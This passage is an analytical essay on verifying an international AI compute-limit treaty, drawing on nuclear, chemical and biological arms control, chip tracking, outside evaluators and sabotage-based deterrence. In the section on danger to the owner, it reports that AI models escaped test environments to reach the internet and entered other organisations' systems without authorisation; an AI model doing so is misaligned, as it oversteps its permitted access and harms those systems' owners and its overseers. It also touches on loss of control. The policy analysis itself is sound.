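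To test this, Vaynman and Volpe tried to cover every technology that states have used as a weapon, or as a vehicle for one, since the industrial revolution. They left out communications equipment, manufacturing methods and components such as microchips. They checked their list against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010 and arrived at 24 technologies. Some of these changed cells over time, which gave 29 episodes. For each episode they wrote a case study, scored the two properties and compared the theory's prediction with what states had agreed or failed to agree.

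By their own judgement, 23 episodes strongly support the theory, one moderately supports it, five are neutral and none contradicts it. That looks almost too good, partly because of how they count failures to agree. They count the lack of any agreement on motor vehicles as strong support, because the theory predicts failure there. But they count the lack of any agreement on early firearms and hypersonic missiles as neutral, even though the theory predicts modest prospects for both. They explain that other factors made arms control unattractive in those two cases. That may well be true, but it makes it hard for any failure to count against the theory.

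The technologies that changed cells are better evidence, because the states involved stayed the same. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme, and a proposed freeze on missiles failed because the United States wanted to inspect both programmes. By the early 1970s missiles sat in hardened silos and looked quite different from space rockets. The United States stopped asking for inspectors, and the two countries agreed on limits. Space technology moved the opposite way. The superpowers banned nuclear weapons in orbit in 1967, when satellites had few uses and American intelligence could tell what each was for. Talks on anti-satellite weapons then failed three times between 1978 and 1989. By then a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and armies and companies depended on satellites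 they did not want the other side to examine.

Coe and Jane Vaynman attribute the 1972 missile agreement to better spy satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe think changes in the rockets mattered more. American intelligence reports from 1971 describe growing physical differences between Soviet missiles and space rockets. But the United States needed satellites to see those differences, so the two causes are hard to separate.

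### Why nuclear plants could admit inspectors

Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are about as hard to tell apart as those of biology. An enrichment plant can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, and a government can do most of the work towards a bomb within a civilian programme. American officials recognised this in the 1950s. In 1967 one of them wrote that intelligence could often reveal where a nuclear plant was, but usually not what went on inside it.

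States nevertheless accepted inspectors, and Vaynman and Volpe think this was because nuclear technology has few uses and is separate from the rest of the military and the economy. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about tanks, aircraft or other industries. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but only secrets about nuclear technology. They also saw an advantage in inspections, because the Soviet Union would have less reason to attack if it could see that West Germany was not building a bomb.

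Inspectors also have something to count. Every nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are scarce and slow to make. The safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency, its system of measurements, seals, cameras and visits, are therefore built around this fissile material. For each period, inspectors calculate

missing material = opening stock + arrivals − shipments − closing stock

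If the result is well above zero, the plant's operators have to explain it. Inspectors can do much of this checking without studying how a plant works. In 1965 Glenn Seaborg, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, suggested checking enrichment plants from the edge of the process buildings, by measuring the electricity and uranium that went in and the enriched product and waste that came out.

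Counting is less reliable at very large plants. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. If a plant handled 8,000 kilograms a year and measured it to within 1 per cent, as much as 80 kilograms could go missing without being noticed in the measurements. Cameras and seals help detect losses that measurement would miss.

Counting also works only for material that inspectors know about. In the 1980s, Iraq kept its declared reactors under safeguards while it secretly tried to enrich uranium elsewhere. Mohamed ElBaradei, who later ran the agency, compared its role at the time to "a beat cop with a blindfold". In 1997 the agency adopted a voluntary additional agreement that gave inspectors more information and wider access to look for undeclared work.

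These wider powers stop well short of letting inspectors search the armed forces. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran let inspectors closely monitor reactors and enrichment plants, but not the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Critics called this a loophole. Coe and Vaynman reply that Iran might have rejected any deal that opened those bases, because the United States could have used what inspectors learned to choose targets. The worry was reasonable, since the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, though it had little need for inspectors to find well-known sites such as Natanz.

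Biological weapons have no equivalent of fissile material, since no single scarce ingredient distinguishes a weapons programme from a vaccine factory. Germs also reproduce, so an inspector who accounted for every vial in a laboratory's freezer in January would know little about what the laboratory could have by March. UNSCOM did well by tracing Iraq's bulk purchases, but it was looking for large-scale production in a country with a small pharmaceutical industry. The method would be much less useful where hundreds of companies buy such supplies.

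### Chemistry and biology have the same scores

Vaynman and Volpe rate chemical technology and biotechnology since 1953 identically, as hard to distinguish, with low military integration and high civilian integration. Yet they place chemistry in the cell where intrusive inspection is possible and biology in the dead zone. These placements match the treaties, since the CWC has inspectors and the BWC does not.

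*Dual Use Deception* calls chemistry's mix of low military and high civilian integration unique, although its table of results gives biology and airships the same mix. Vaynman and Volpe explain more fully in the online appendix why chemistry and biology differed. When the two integration scores differ, they ask whether military or commercial worries mattered more in the negotiations. Chemical companies disliked inspection but were used to it, because governments already regulated them heavily. Their technology was also mature and widely known by the 1990s, so an inspector could learn little of value. Biotechnology companies were still making discoveries that competitors would have paid for, and they strongly opposed inspections.

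These differences were real and probably important, but the argument is close to circular. The theory is supposed to predict how negotiations will turn out, but Vaynman and Volpe use the negotiations to decide what it predicts. They say elsewhere that governments care most about military secrets and somewhat less about commercial ones. By that rule, both technologies belong with nuclear power, where inspection is possible, and the BWC's lack of inspectors would be evidence against the theory.

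The dates are a further problem. Vaynman and Volpe start biology's highly integrated period in 1953, when scientists discovered the structure of DNA. But in the appendix they date the explosion in commercial uses to 1973, when researchers learned to modify living organisms, and regulators approved the first genetically engineered drug only in 1982. Governments had finished negotiating the BWC by 1972. According to the appendix, its drafters already saw biology spreading through science and industry, but there was not yet much of a biotechnology industry to protect. The Soviet Union's refusal to admit inspectors, which the appendix also mentions, is a simpler explanation for the treaty's lack of inspections.

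That refusal depended on politics as well as technology. In 1987, the Soviet Union accepted inspectors at its missile plants and also agreed to on-site inspection for chemical weapons, although inspecting for chemical weapons had not become any easier.

Vaynman and Volpe's theory explains the rejected BWC protocol of 2001 better than the original treaty, because by 2001 the United States had a large biotechnology industry with secrets to protect. The theory would explain both the chemical and biotechnology industries better if it measured how much a visitor could learn that competitors did not already know, instead of how widely a technology is used. Researchers could use this measure to distinguish chemistry from biology without first looking at the treaties, and could estimate it for a new technology before talks began.

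Moving biology to another cell would change only one of the 29 episodes, so the theory could still hold. But chemistry and biology are the closest thing in the data to a controlled comparison, because they have the same scores and different treaties. This suggests that a government can't determine from the two scores alone whether inspection is achievable.

### Honest laboratories that look guilty

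Inspectors who gained access to biological laboratories would also find that some innocent work looks suspicious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 of a country's 1,000 laboratories do illicit work, and that inspectors detect illicit work 90 per cent of the time and wrongly suspect an honest laboratory 5 per cent of the time.

| | Laboratories | Chance of raising suspicion | Expected number under suspicion |
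|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit | 5 | 90% | 4.5 |
| Honest | 995 | 5% | about 50 |

The inspectors would suspect 4 or 5 of the illicit laboratories, but also about 50 honest ones. Although they judge any given laboratory correctly about 95 per cent of the time, only about one suspicion in twelve would be correct, because honest laboratories are so much more common.

A second inspection of the suspects, with the same error rates, would leave about 4 illicit laboratories and 2 or 3 honest ones under suspicion. That would be a great improvement, but the estimate assumes that the two inspections make independent mistakes. A laboratory that studies dangerous germs to make vaccines would probably look suspicious both times.

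Information from other sources helps more. If a defector or a purchasing record narrowed the search to 50 laboratories that included all 5 illicit ones, the first inspection would still put 4 or 5 of the illicit laboratories under suspicion, but only 2 or 3 honest ones. The Western teams that visited Biopreparat in the 1990s knew where to look because defectors had told them.

Coe and Vaynman leave false alarms out of their model. They note that a few would not change the results much, but that more frequent ones make a deal harder to sustain, because a state might be punished despite complying. False alarms also help a guilty state, which can point to honest laboratories that inspectors have wrongly suspected. To prove its innocence, an honest state would have to show inspectors much more than a routine visit requires, including the unpublished research and defensive work it most wants to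 protect.

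## Whether violations of an AI agreement could be detected

Suppose the United States and China agreed that nobody in either country would train an AI model using more than 10^27 arithmetic operations. This rule would limit compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply for training and running AI models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains why compute is easier to monitor than the other ingredients of AI. The chips for a large training run fill whole buildings, while data and algorithms take up hardly any space and electricity has too many other uses.

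The number of chips depends on how fast they are. If each performs 10^15 useful operations a second and training lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, a run at the limit needs

10^27 ÷ (10^15 × 8,640,000) ≈ 116,000 chips

About 115,000 chips, at 2 kilowatts each including cooling, would draw about 230 megawatts, roughly as much as 200,000 American homes. These are round numbers for illustration, but power use on this scale is why a compute limit looks easier to police than a ban on biological weapons.

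### Following the chips

One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it buys its most important machines from one Dutch supplier, ASML. Inspectors at a few factories could record each chip's serial number, and other inspectors could later check that the chips were where their owners said. This would work somewhat like nuclear safeguards. Unlike germs, chips cannot be grown from a small sample in a laboratory.

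Chinese factories also make AI chips, so China would have to admit inspectors to them. Chips sold before the agreement are a bigger problem, because nobody has a full record of where they went, and smugglers have already taken some to China in breach of American export controls. If companies had sold 10 million advanced chips and inspectors could trace 99 per cent of them, the other 100,000 would be almost enough for a training run at the limit. Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty at very large plutonium plants.

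The missing chips would still need buildings and power. Satellites can spot the construction work, cooling equipment and power lines of a 230-megawatt site. A state could make detection harder by spreading the chips among dozens of smaller sites, though this would slow the work somewhat, or by putting them in an already known data centre. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods, and they note that finding a data centre reveals little about how its owner uses it.

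States would therefore also have to declare their large groups of chips and what they use them for. Baker and colleagues break the checking of these declarations into four claims that inspectors would have to confirm:

- The declared work took place as described.
- That work obeyed the rule.
- The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
- The state has no undeclared data centres, and no large collection of chips scattered among smaller sites.

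A state that wanted to cheat would look for the claim that inspectors were worst at checking. If inspectors had a 90 per cent chance of catching a lie about any of the first three claims but only a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre, the state would build a hidden data centre, and the whole system would have only about a 20 per cent chance of catching it.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds that the strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures. There may have been unknown ones, since successful cheating would not appear in the record. The paper also finds that an earlier system, which concentrated on declared sites, repeatedly missed undeclared ones, as inspectors learned in Iraq.

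Declaring data centres would also give a rival a list of targets. Baker and colleagues think states could accept this risk, because the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Baker and colleagues reviewed the research, interviewed 18 experts and arrived at six largely separate ways to check compliance:

| Method | How it would work | Main difficulty |
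|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Each chip runs only approved system software and keeps a log of its work | States distrust each other's chip suppliers, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors estimate how much work the chips did and repeat samples of the declared work | Engineers have not solved all the technical problems |
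| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations privately | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

Repeating samples of the work would go roughly as follows. A developer saves copies of a model at intervals during training. Inspectors pick some of the intervals at random, repeat the training between one saved copy and the next on a computer that both sides trust, and see whether they get the same result. If 5 per cent of the intervals in a declaration were false, a check of 60 would find at least one with a probability of

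1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95 per cent

Repeating the training catches false descriptions of declared work but can't reveal undeclared work. To find that, inspectors would have to estimate from power use how much computing the chips could have done, then ask the state to account for any gap between the estimate and what it declared. Small jobs could go unnoticed within the estimate's margin of error. A state might also design its code and data to fool the repeated training, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such tricks as an open problem.

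The trusted computer could also protect secrets. The developer would load its model in encrypted form, the inspectors' program would test it, and the computer would output only a pass or fail. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced chips with a feature called Confidential Computing that works similarly, and the UK AI Security Institute has used it in a trial with the AI company Anthropic. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the current versions, a weakness that matters much more when the other party is a foreign intelligence service than in a friendly trial.

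If engineers could make the feature secure, it would weaken Coe and Vaynman's main reason for pessimism about arms control, which is that inspectors who can detect cheating also learn military secrets. Inspectors of Soviet missiles had a tool with the same purpose. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors counted neutrons to tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked identical from the outside.

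Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent of this measurement, because researchers can't yet examine a model and agree on whether it will cause harm. This is a strong objection to a rule about what models may do, but a weaker one to a limit on compute, because inspectors can count chips and operations without understanding the model. However, the number of operations is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

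### What is ready now

The three methods that rely on people need no new technology, and states could start using them almost at once. It is less clear whether the others would be ready in time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a government that prioritized verification could have minimal versions in months and more robust ones in a few years, although many of the mechanisms were still only ideas. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) sorted 20 mechanisms by feasibility. Most of those close to ready help a government monitor chips or administer its own rules. The ones a treaty would need most, such as meters built into chips and proof of how a developer trained a model, were still in research and development.

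An agreement signed next year would therefore have to rely mostly on informants and spies, as Western governments did with Biopreparat. Informants may come forward too late, since a large training run can finish in a few months. Whistleblower programmes might encourage them to come forward sooner, but these programmes would have to work in countries that imprison people for revealing state secrets.

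Baker recommends starting with an incomplete verification system and improving it, because every strong nuclear system grew out of a weaker one. The superpowers inspected each other's medium-range missiles before they allowed inspections of the long-range missiles they cared about more. The recommendation seems right, though members of the BWC also began with an incomplete system and have been trying to improve it since 1986.

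### When a banned model needs fewer chips

A fixed compute limit gets weaker every year, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. States could leave the limit at 10^27 operations and accept that the models below it will become more capable. They could also lower it each year to keep the same models out of reach, but then inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller violations. The table shows how many chips a 100-day run would need if a model that took 116,000 chips at the start became cheaper to train at two invented rates:

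| Years after the agreement | Chips needed if efficiency doubles each year | Chips needed if it improves fivefold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| 1 | 58,000 | 23,000 |
| 2 | 29,000 | 4,600 |
| 3 | 14,000 | 930 |
| 4 | 7,200 | 190 |

The methods Baker and colleagues describe are meant for projects that use at least thousands of chips over several months. At the slower rate, the banned run would remain large enough for these methods to detect for about five years. At the faster rate, it would become too small in the third year, when it would need only 930 chips, which would draw less than 2 megawatts and fit in an ordinary industrial building. If robust tools take a few years to develop, they could be ready just as violations become too small for them to detect.

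*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) measured past progress by training small models with the methods and data that were public in each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 12, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. If the two effects multiply, efficiency improved 44-fold in six years, or a little less than doubling every year.

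Their largest runs used only a hundred-millionth of the compute in the hypothetical limit, so progress at the frontier may have been faster. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large runs more than small ones. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a technique raises a small run's efficiency by only 10% but quadruples the efficiency of a run 100,000 times larger. This would help inspectors a little, because anyone who shrank a run to hide it would lose some of the benefit of these improvements.

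Progress may also have sped up sharply in 2026. In November, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI. They found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

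This does not mean compute needs are falling seven times as fast, since a company can also reduce loss by using more chips. A forum user, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers the more ordinary explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then solved the problem, applied the accumulated research all at once and caught up on compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the bend in the curve is a measurement error, and notes that OpenAI had little text to test on. Mowshowitz doubts it is an error. He also quotes a METR staff member who thinks efficiency gains account for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. A government would be taking a risk if it designed a treaty that assumed efficiency will only double each year.

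Baker and colleagues conclude that no agreement is likely to keep a given capability out of reach forever. They think governments could instead use verification to supervise the most advanced models, which would give them time to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. States could gain more time by also restricting chip production and perhaps large experiments on algorithms, but these restrictions would have serious drawbacks.

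Pachocki suggests using loss as a shared safety measure. A limit on loss would adjust automatically for better methods, because loss measures the result of training rather than the compute used. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic by publishing the company's loss curve, but pointed out that loss does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and follow instructions. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, largely because of reinforcement learning. A limit on loss alone would encourage companies to put more effort into that stage.

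A rival would also find loss harder to verify than compute. An inspector can count chips without access to the model, but has to test the model itself to measure its loss. The results also depend on the test text and on how a model divides text into pieces, so figures from different companies are hard to compare. For now, the two published curves are voluntary declarations that no outsider has checked, much like the forms BWC members submit each year.

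### Does AI belong with biology?

AI shares several of the features that make biological weapons hard to control. A trained model consists of numbers called weights, stored in files that are easy to copy. Nobody can recall a model once it has been stolen or published. Companies in both the United States and China publish the weights of capable models, so a state could train one of these further. A sensible limit on training compute would have to include the compute used to train the original model, which inspectors might not know.

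AI training is also hard to distinguish from other computing, because the same chips can answer customers' questions or run scientific simulations. Reinforcement learning makes this even harder. The model produces huge numbers of answers and learns from the ones that score well, and much of this work is the same as serving customers.

Unlike germs, a stolen AI model can't be used without chips, and running it on a large scale takes a great many. This makes widespread secret use harder, but Baker and colleagues caution that a frontier model might be dangerous even on a small scale.

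Vaynman and Volpe tested their theory on agreements up to 2010, before frontier AI existed, but their two criteria are easy to apply to it. Distinguishability is low, because an army and a bank can use the same model in the same data centre, and switching between their tasks may take only new instructions. Integration is already high in the civilian economy and rising in the armed forces. Fujimoto and Benz describe partnerships between defence contractors and leading AI companies, and American plans to use AI to sort information for commanders. An inspector in a large data centre might therefore get close to many secrets. By these criteria, AI belongs in the "dead zone" with biotechnology and cyber weapons, where Vaynman and Volpe expect arms control to fail.

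This assessment is probably too pessimistic about a compute limit, because the limit would apply to military and civilian models alike. Inspectors would only have to tell a large training run from a smaller one, which is more like measuring a battleship than judging what a laboratory intends to do with a germ. As long as a banned run needs 116,000 chips, AI is closer to warships, where military and civilian uses are highly integrated but states can learn a lot from outside. As the number of chips needed falls, AI would move into the "dead zone", where integration is high and states can learn little from outside, as space technology did.

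### Outside evaluators in AI companies

At least one leading AI company has begun to let outsiders see much of what it does. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a team from METR would have much the same access as employees. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or was commercially sensitive. Instead, it would let evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions.

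Sizov (2026) reports on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA that six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk teams. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Under the terms Sizov describes, Anthropic can't veto what the researchers publish, but it can require them to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may state publicly whether it thinks a deletion was justified.

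Anthropic also works with other evaluators, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. It is in early talks with several more, including Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. It had already signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed an early-warning threshold that Anthropic had set. This suggests that evaluators can remain independent of a company that hosts them.

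The arrangement has also shown how much a company will want to hide. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders could not see most of the key evidence behind them.

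That may be good enough for people who trust METR, but a rival government would be unlikely to accept it. METR works at Anthropic by invitation, and it assesses the risks from the company's models rather than searching for hidden data centres. Inspectors under a treaty would need access that the host could not withdraw when they found something embarrassing. They would also work for a government that might use what they learned to improve its own models or plan an attack. Chinese inspectors would want to see the sort of details that Anthropic removed to avoid helping its competitors, and those are the details that the American government would least want to show them.

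States might accept more intrusion if they became more frightened of AI. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) studied five security arrangements, including the BWC and the CWC. They expect the openness allowed to depend on how serious governments think the danger is. Until then, Chinese and American officials would have to take the word of each other's evaluators for what lay behind the deletions.

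## What states would gain by breaking an AI agreement

The chemical and biological weapons bans cost civilian industry fairly little. Chemical companies have to declare some of their activities and admit OPCW inspectors, but they can still sell their ordinary products. A drug company in a BWC member state can keep making vaccines and loses nothing by not making weapons. A limit of 10^27 operations would cost AI companies much more, because it would stop them from building the models they most want to sell.

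Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a stock market listing set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, while OpenAI was seeking investment at about $1.4 trillion. A limit wouldn't wipe out these valuations, because companies could still sell smaller models and wouldn't lose customers to each other if the rule held them all back equally. But a company that broke the rule alone could take customers from all the others, so cheating would be most profitable when everyone else complied.

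### Military value

The military gain could be larger still. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that a state might get a weapon that overpowers rivals but leaves their nuclear deterrent intact, such as a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. A greater gain would be something that cancels the deterrent, such as sensors that locate nuclear submarines or defences that stop a retaliatory strike.

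They think AI could produce such weapons by speeding up research, including research on AI itself. In their example, one AI does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed, and its owner runs 10,000 copies. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, the owner would complete a decade of AI development in a year. A six-month lead could then equal five years of progress at the old pace.

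An AI lead would be worth much less if the other side could still retaliate with nuclear weapons, and Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, gives good reason to think it could. Governments can cut nuclear command systems off from outside networks, and an attempt to disable every warhead would probably miss some, perhaps dozens. But states act on what they fear, and *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) points out that the prospect of permanent domination could alarm foreign governments even though it is deeply uncertain whether such domination is technically possible.

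The great powers gave up chemical and biological weapons partly because they had better weapons. They may see advanced AI as the better weapon, which makes it much more like nuclear weapons. Scharre and Lamberth note that states find it easier to forgo a weapon before their armed forces depend on it, which favours an early agreement. But they also note that states may hesitate to give up something whose value they don't yet know.

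### What the rule would forbid

Any soldier can understand "no gas", but Scharre and Lamberth compare "no AI" to a promise of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century. Nobody could have said whether such a promise covered a civilian railway that carried troops. Scharre and Lamberth think states could still agree to limit particular military uses of AI, as they did with some products of industrial chemistry.

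A compute limit, such as 10^27 operations per training run, is much clearer than "no AI" because a run either exceeds it or doesn't. It would still need detailed rules. Suppose a company trained three models with 4 × 10^26 operations each and then combined them. Each run would be legal, but together they would use 1.2 × 10^27 operations, which is over the limit. Negotiators would also have to decide whether to count the compute that one model uses to write training material for another.

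An agreement with complicated rules can still work. Scharre and Lamberth observe that American and Soviet nuclear treaties had many such rules and worked for a time, because only two parties had to agree and the rules applied in peacetime.

They also warn that technical details go out of date, so a ban on a new technology lasts longer if it covers what a weapon is for. The BWC followed that principle, which made it durable but very hard to verify. A compute limit would be easier to verify but would soon go out of date.

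### Who would have to agree

Few countries can train models at the limit today. Scharre and Lamberth expect arms control to be easier when fewer states have to agree, so an AI agreement would have an advantage over the BWC, which has to cover any country with a decent laboratory. The United States and China would matter most, along with the countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking machines. But the advantage would shrink as better methods reduced the number of chips needed for a forbidden training run.

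Fujimoto and Benz repeat Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison's point that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas private companies are leading the development of AI. A company may care less than a government about a national agreement, and more about a competitor's next product. But companies don't pose Hobbes's problem of having no sovereign, because Washington or Beijing could compel them to obey a limit. It's harder to know whether each government would want to enforce the limit once its own companies were ahead.

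Countries without frontier models would probably want something in return for not building them. Wasil and colleagues found precedents in the agencies that inspect nuclear and chemical plants, both of which help members with peaceful uses of the technology. The nuclear agency also gives advanced countries extra influence by reserving 13 of the 35 seats on its board for them. An AI agreement could similarly give the leading powers more say and everyone else access to approved models.

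### Danger to the owner

Germ weapons can harm the people who make them, as happened in the Sverdlovsk accident. Similarly, the developers of frontier AI could lose control of it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta have disclosed similar incidents. According to Basu, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

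This danger should make leaders more cautious, but how cautious depends on what they think a rival will do. Suppose a leader values winning the race at 10, losing control of the AI at −100 and a continued balance of power at 0. If *q* is the chance of losing control, racing is worthwhile only if

10 × (1 − *q*) − 100 × *q* > 0

which means that *q* must be below about 9 per cent. Now suppose the leader is sure that a rival will win otherwise, and values that outcome at −50. Racing then looks better whenever

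10 × (1 − *q*) − 100 × *q* > −50

which holds for any *q* below about 55 per cent. The numbers are invented, but Hendrycks and colleagues fear this sort of reasoning, and think officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind. They contrast this with the first atomic bomb test. The physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

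If both sides trusted an agreement, the leader would face the first calculation again, because no rival would be about to win. But the danger to the owner might restrain almost no one if neither side trusted it.

### Stigma

There is little stigma against training a large AI model, and the US government advertises AI in a way that no modern government would advertise nerve gas. On the day President Trump presented the White House accord, he also launched an AI-powered government website and ordered federal agencies to call the technology "Super Intelligence".

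Scharre and Lamberth trace the bans on chemical and biological weapons partly to ancient prohibitions on poison, and AI has no comparable history of prohibition. They also point out that people did not fully grasp the horror of gas and nuclear weapons until armies had used them. If a stigma against dangerous AI also forms only after a disaster, it could come too late to help.

Campaigners are already trying to create a taboo around AI. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the launch of Team Human, a public movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down. It will probably be hard to make people feel revulsion at a number of computing operations, but they might feel it more readily about something they can picture, such as a company that lets AI systems design their own successors with nobody watching.

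### Sabotage as a reprisal

A country that suffers a gas attack can reply with gas. If a rival secretly trains a forbidden model, the closest equivalent response is to train one too, which ends the agreement and may come too late. Trade penalties are possible, but the United States already restricts sales of AI chips to China, so it has less left to threaten China with.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore propose that states stop a dangerous project before it succeeds. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other. They think the situation already exists, because rivals will sabotage any project that threatens their survival, and they want governments to make the threat explicit and orderly. Their example of an escalation ladder runs roughly as follows:

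1. Spies watch the rival's developers, their devices and their buildings.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly degrade the training, steal the model or make chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks disable data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Missiles or other physical attacks destroy the same targets.
5. The attacker threatens things that have nothing to do with AI, or a wider conflict begins.

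They expect physical attacks to be unnecessary in most cases. They estimate that burying a data centre to protect it would make construction take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in.

The proposal also asks states to stay vulnerable on purpose, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1972 when they limited their missile defences. States would build large data centres far from cities, explain in advance what would provoke them, and allow enough inspection to distinguish a bid for dominance from an ordinary chatbot service.

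Sabotage is an attractive way to enforce the compute limit because the injured state could act on its own, without asking the Security Council. States themselves would control the use of force, as they do with nuclear deterrence.

### Would the threat deter anyone?

Critics doubt that the threat of attack is strong enough to deter states. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, quote an objection by Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, that a state loses its project whether it gives it up or carries on and is attacked, so it might as well try. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, by David Abecassis, argues similarly that an attack would not harm a determined rival enough.

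The objection is easier to judge with some arithmetic. Let *G* be what the state would gain from the model, *K* what the project costs and *p* the chance that rivals find and stop it. If losing the project is the only penalty, the state goes ahead when

(1 − *p*) × *G* > *K*

Suppose the project costs $100 billion. If success is worth $1 trillion, rivals need at least a 90 per cent chance of stopping it to deter the state. If success is worth $10 trillion, they need at least a 99 per cent chance. As the prize grows, rivals must be nearly certain of stopping the project, unless they also punish the state in some other way.

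Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage could be useful even if it deterred nobody. It would slow the project and make the developer spend money on protection instead of research. If the developer ignored every warning, other governments would also learn how far it was prepared to go. This is a fair defence of sabotage as a way to gain time, but it gives up part of the comparison with nuclear deterrence, which is supposed to prevent an attack.

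In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney question whether either side could gain a decisive lead when the United States and China are probably only months apart. They also argue that retaliation would be less reliable than under nuclear deterrence, and that the victim might not know who had attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that their scheme needs neither retaliation nor attribution, because sabotage ruins a training run whether or not the attacker is identified. They also expect automated research to turn a small lead into a large one. They seem right that stopping a project doesn't require attribution, but an anonymous attack is a poor way to send a warning, and the victim might blame the wrong country.

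### Would states know when to attack?

To sabotage a project at the right time, rivals also have to know what it is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe one another's progress than the proposal assumes, so they might miss a real threat or attack a harmless data centre. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any AI race dangerous, with or without their proposal, and that they recommend inspections for this reason. Both points are true, but their reply makes sabotage depend on the verification it was supposed to work without.

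There is also no obvious moment to act. Delaney describes how the United States could add chips and enlarge its training runs in such small steps that China never saw a clear reason to intervene. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can deter too. American generals have said they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be. A compute limit would help by giving both sides a line agreed in advance.

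The most serious worry is that sabotage would start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja compare their idea to American attempts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force, and *Superintelligence Strategy* cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian enrichment equipment. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. No nuclear-armed state has bombed another's weapons laboratories, and Delaney notes that nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct conflict. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the fear of a race would also make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war.

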